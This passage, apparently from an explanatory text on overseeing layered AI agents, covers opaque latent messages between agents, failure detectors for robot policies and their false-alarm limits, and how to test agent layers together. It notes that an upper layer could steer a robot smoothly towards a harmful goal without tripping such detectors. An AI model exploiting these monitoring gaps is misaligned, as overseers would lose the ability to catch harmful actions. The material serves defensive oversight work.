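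Accuracy depended a good deal on the written answers. It fell to 50.3% when the agents exchanged only latents between rounds, and was 56.9% when the same agents wrote out their explanations instead of using latents. The latents mainly made the messages shorter and had little effect on accuracy.

This design is better for oversight than latents alone because a person can see that an agent answered B and later changed to A, although the reasons stay in the latents. Mou and colleagues found that the latents clustered by subject, and that agents attended heavily to each other's latents when composing their own. They caution that attention does not establish cause, and describe the latent part of the messages as still opaque.

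Probes can extract particular properties from such vectors, but a property that a probe can extract may have no effect on what the model does next (see the section on sequence models). A reviewer who decodes part of a message should therefore change that part and check whether the receiver's behaviour changes as expected.

### Detecting failure from internal features

Sometimes people only need to know whether the robot is about to fail, not what a latent means. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that computes a failure score at every step from the last-layer features of a vision-language-action model. The detector is a network with one or two layers, trained on successful and failed attempts at several tasks. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

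In simulation, failures at different tasks often produced similar features, so a detector trained on some tasks can work on others. The table shows how well one version of the detector separated failures from successes. A score of 80 means that the detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success 80% of the time. Random guessing would score 50.

| Robot policy and simulator | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
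|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| A reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 |
| Average | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The best alternative averaged 73.9 on new tasks. The researchers compared attempts at each task over the same number of steps, because the LIBERO simulator ends an attempt when the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue until time runs out. Otherwise, a detector that only counted steps would look perfect.

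Results were much weaker on a real Franka arm. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, and no detector scored above 64 on tasks it had not been trained on. They suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

False alarms were also hard to control. *SAFE* uses conformal prediction to set its alarm threshold from past successful attempts, so that the rate of false alarms on future successes should not exceed a chosen limit. This works only if the future attempts resemble the past ones. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate was close to the limit on two of five benchmarks and higher on the other three.

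Even a moderate false-alarm rate is a problem when failures are uncommon. Suppose a robot fails 5% of the time, and a detector catches 80% of failures but raises an alarm in 20% of successful attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it would catch 40 of the 50 failures and raise 190 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in five would be real, so the people supervising the robot might soon stop responding to alarms.

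Later detectors address some of these weaknesses. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that when the images or instructions change after calibration, a detector based on internal features can raise the alarm late or not at all. It therefore includes deliberately altered scenes and instructions in training and calibration. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals. One works best when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements, and the other when it repeats an action in a loop or falls back on a default movement. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

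Examples of failure are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and may not include the kinds of failure that occur later. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore detects failures without such examples, by making small changes to the policy's weights and measuring how much the resulting actions differ.

All these detectors look for task failure, which is different from harm. A robot that knocks a cup aside on the way to a plate and then completes its task counts as a success in the training data. If an upper layer steers the robot skilfully towards a harmful goal, the robot may not show the hesitation or jerky movement that these detectors use as signs of failure. A failure detector can signal when a supervisor should step in, but it can't replace a check on the upper layer's goal.

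### Reviewing the layers and the pair

A reviewer must test each layer alone and then the two together, because both layers can pass their own tests and still fail as a pair. Suppose the cart's lower layer is a = 0.5 + 2z, and the upper layer has learned to choose z = 1.25 to move the cart 3 cm forward. Engineers then retrain the lower layer, which becomes a = 0.5 − 2z. A sampling test of the lower layer draws z from a Gaussian that is symmetric around zero, so it produces the same actions equally often before and after retraining. The upper layer hasn't changed and still chooses z = 1.25 to move the cart forward, but this now moves it 2 cm backwards.

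Testing the lower layer alone is still useful because it helps show what any upper layer could make the robot do. At this stage, testers can sample at random and also search deliberately for unsafe outcomes. If the search finds a harmful action, the designers know that the agent's safety depends on the upper layer never choosing it.

A reviewer can learn less from testing the upper layer alone, since its latent commands mean nothing without the lower layer. The reviewer can still examine the reward used to train the upper layer, check whether its latents stay within the range that the lower layer received in training, and see whether they change when the instruction changes. This last check can't show whether the lower layer's actions depend on the latents.

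Only a test of the pair can catch that second problem. The reviewer can keep the scene fixed, replace the command with one from another task, and see whether the behaviour changes, as Du and colleagues did with their messages. The test should also change the instruction partway through a task, since Losey and colleagues' simulated users got stuck only when they changed their minds.

Two competent agents can work together poorly if they were trained separately. Mou and colleagues tested agents that had learned separately to produce mixed messages but had never practised with each other's. These agents had an accuracy of 43.6%, and 22% of their outputs had the wrong format. Agents trained together had an accuracy of 57.8%.

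The parts that connect the layers need the same scrutiny. When Du and colleagues trained a version of Interlat without the adapter, the second agent still wrote fluent, coherent text but completed only about 4% of the tasks, so reading its text would not have revealed the failure. Liu and colleagues' steering also failed when they replaced the random matrix between the layers, although neither layer had changed.

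Reviewers should test the two layers together again after any change to either layer or to the connection between them. A failure detector also needs recalibration, because its threshold comes from the old agent's successful attempts. Gao and colleagues write that engineers need to validate new weights before release for robots in general, and that reliability depends on how the models work with sensors, memory and controllers.

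Repeating every test after every update would take a lot of work, so a reviewer can begin by replaying a fixed set of starting states and latents and comparing the outcomes with earlier records. In the cart example, replaying z = 1.25 once would reveal the reversed direction. Even if the outcomes match, the reviewer still needs to run the other tests, because the update may have changed how the agent responds to latents outside the set. The main exception is a restriction built into the lower layer for every possible latent, which the reviewer needs to check again only when that layer changes.
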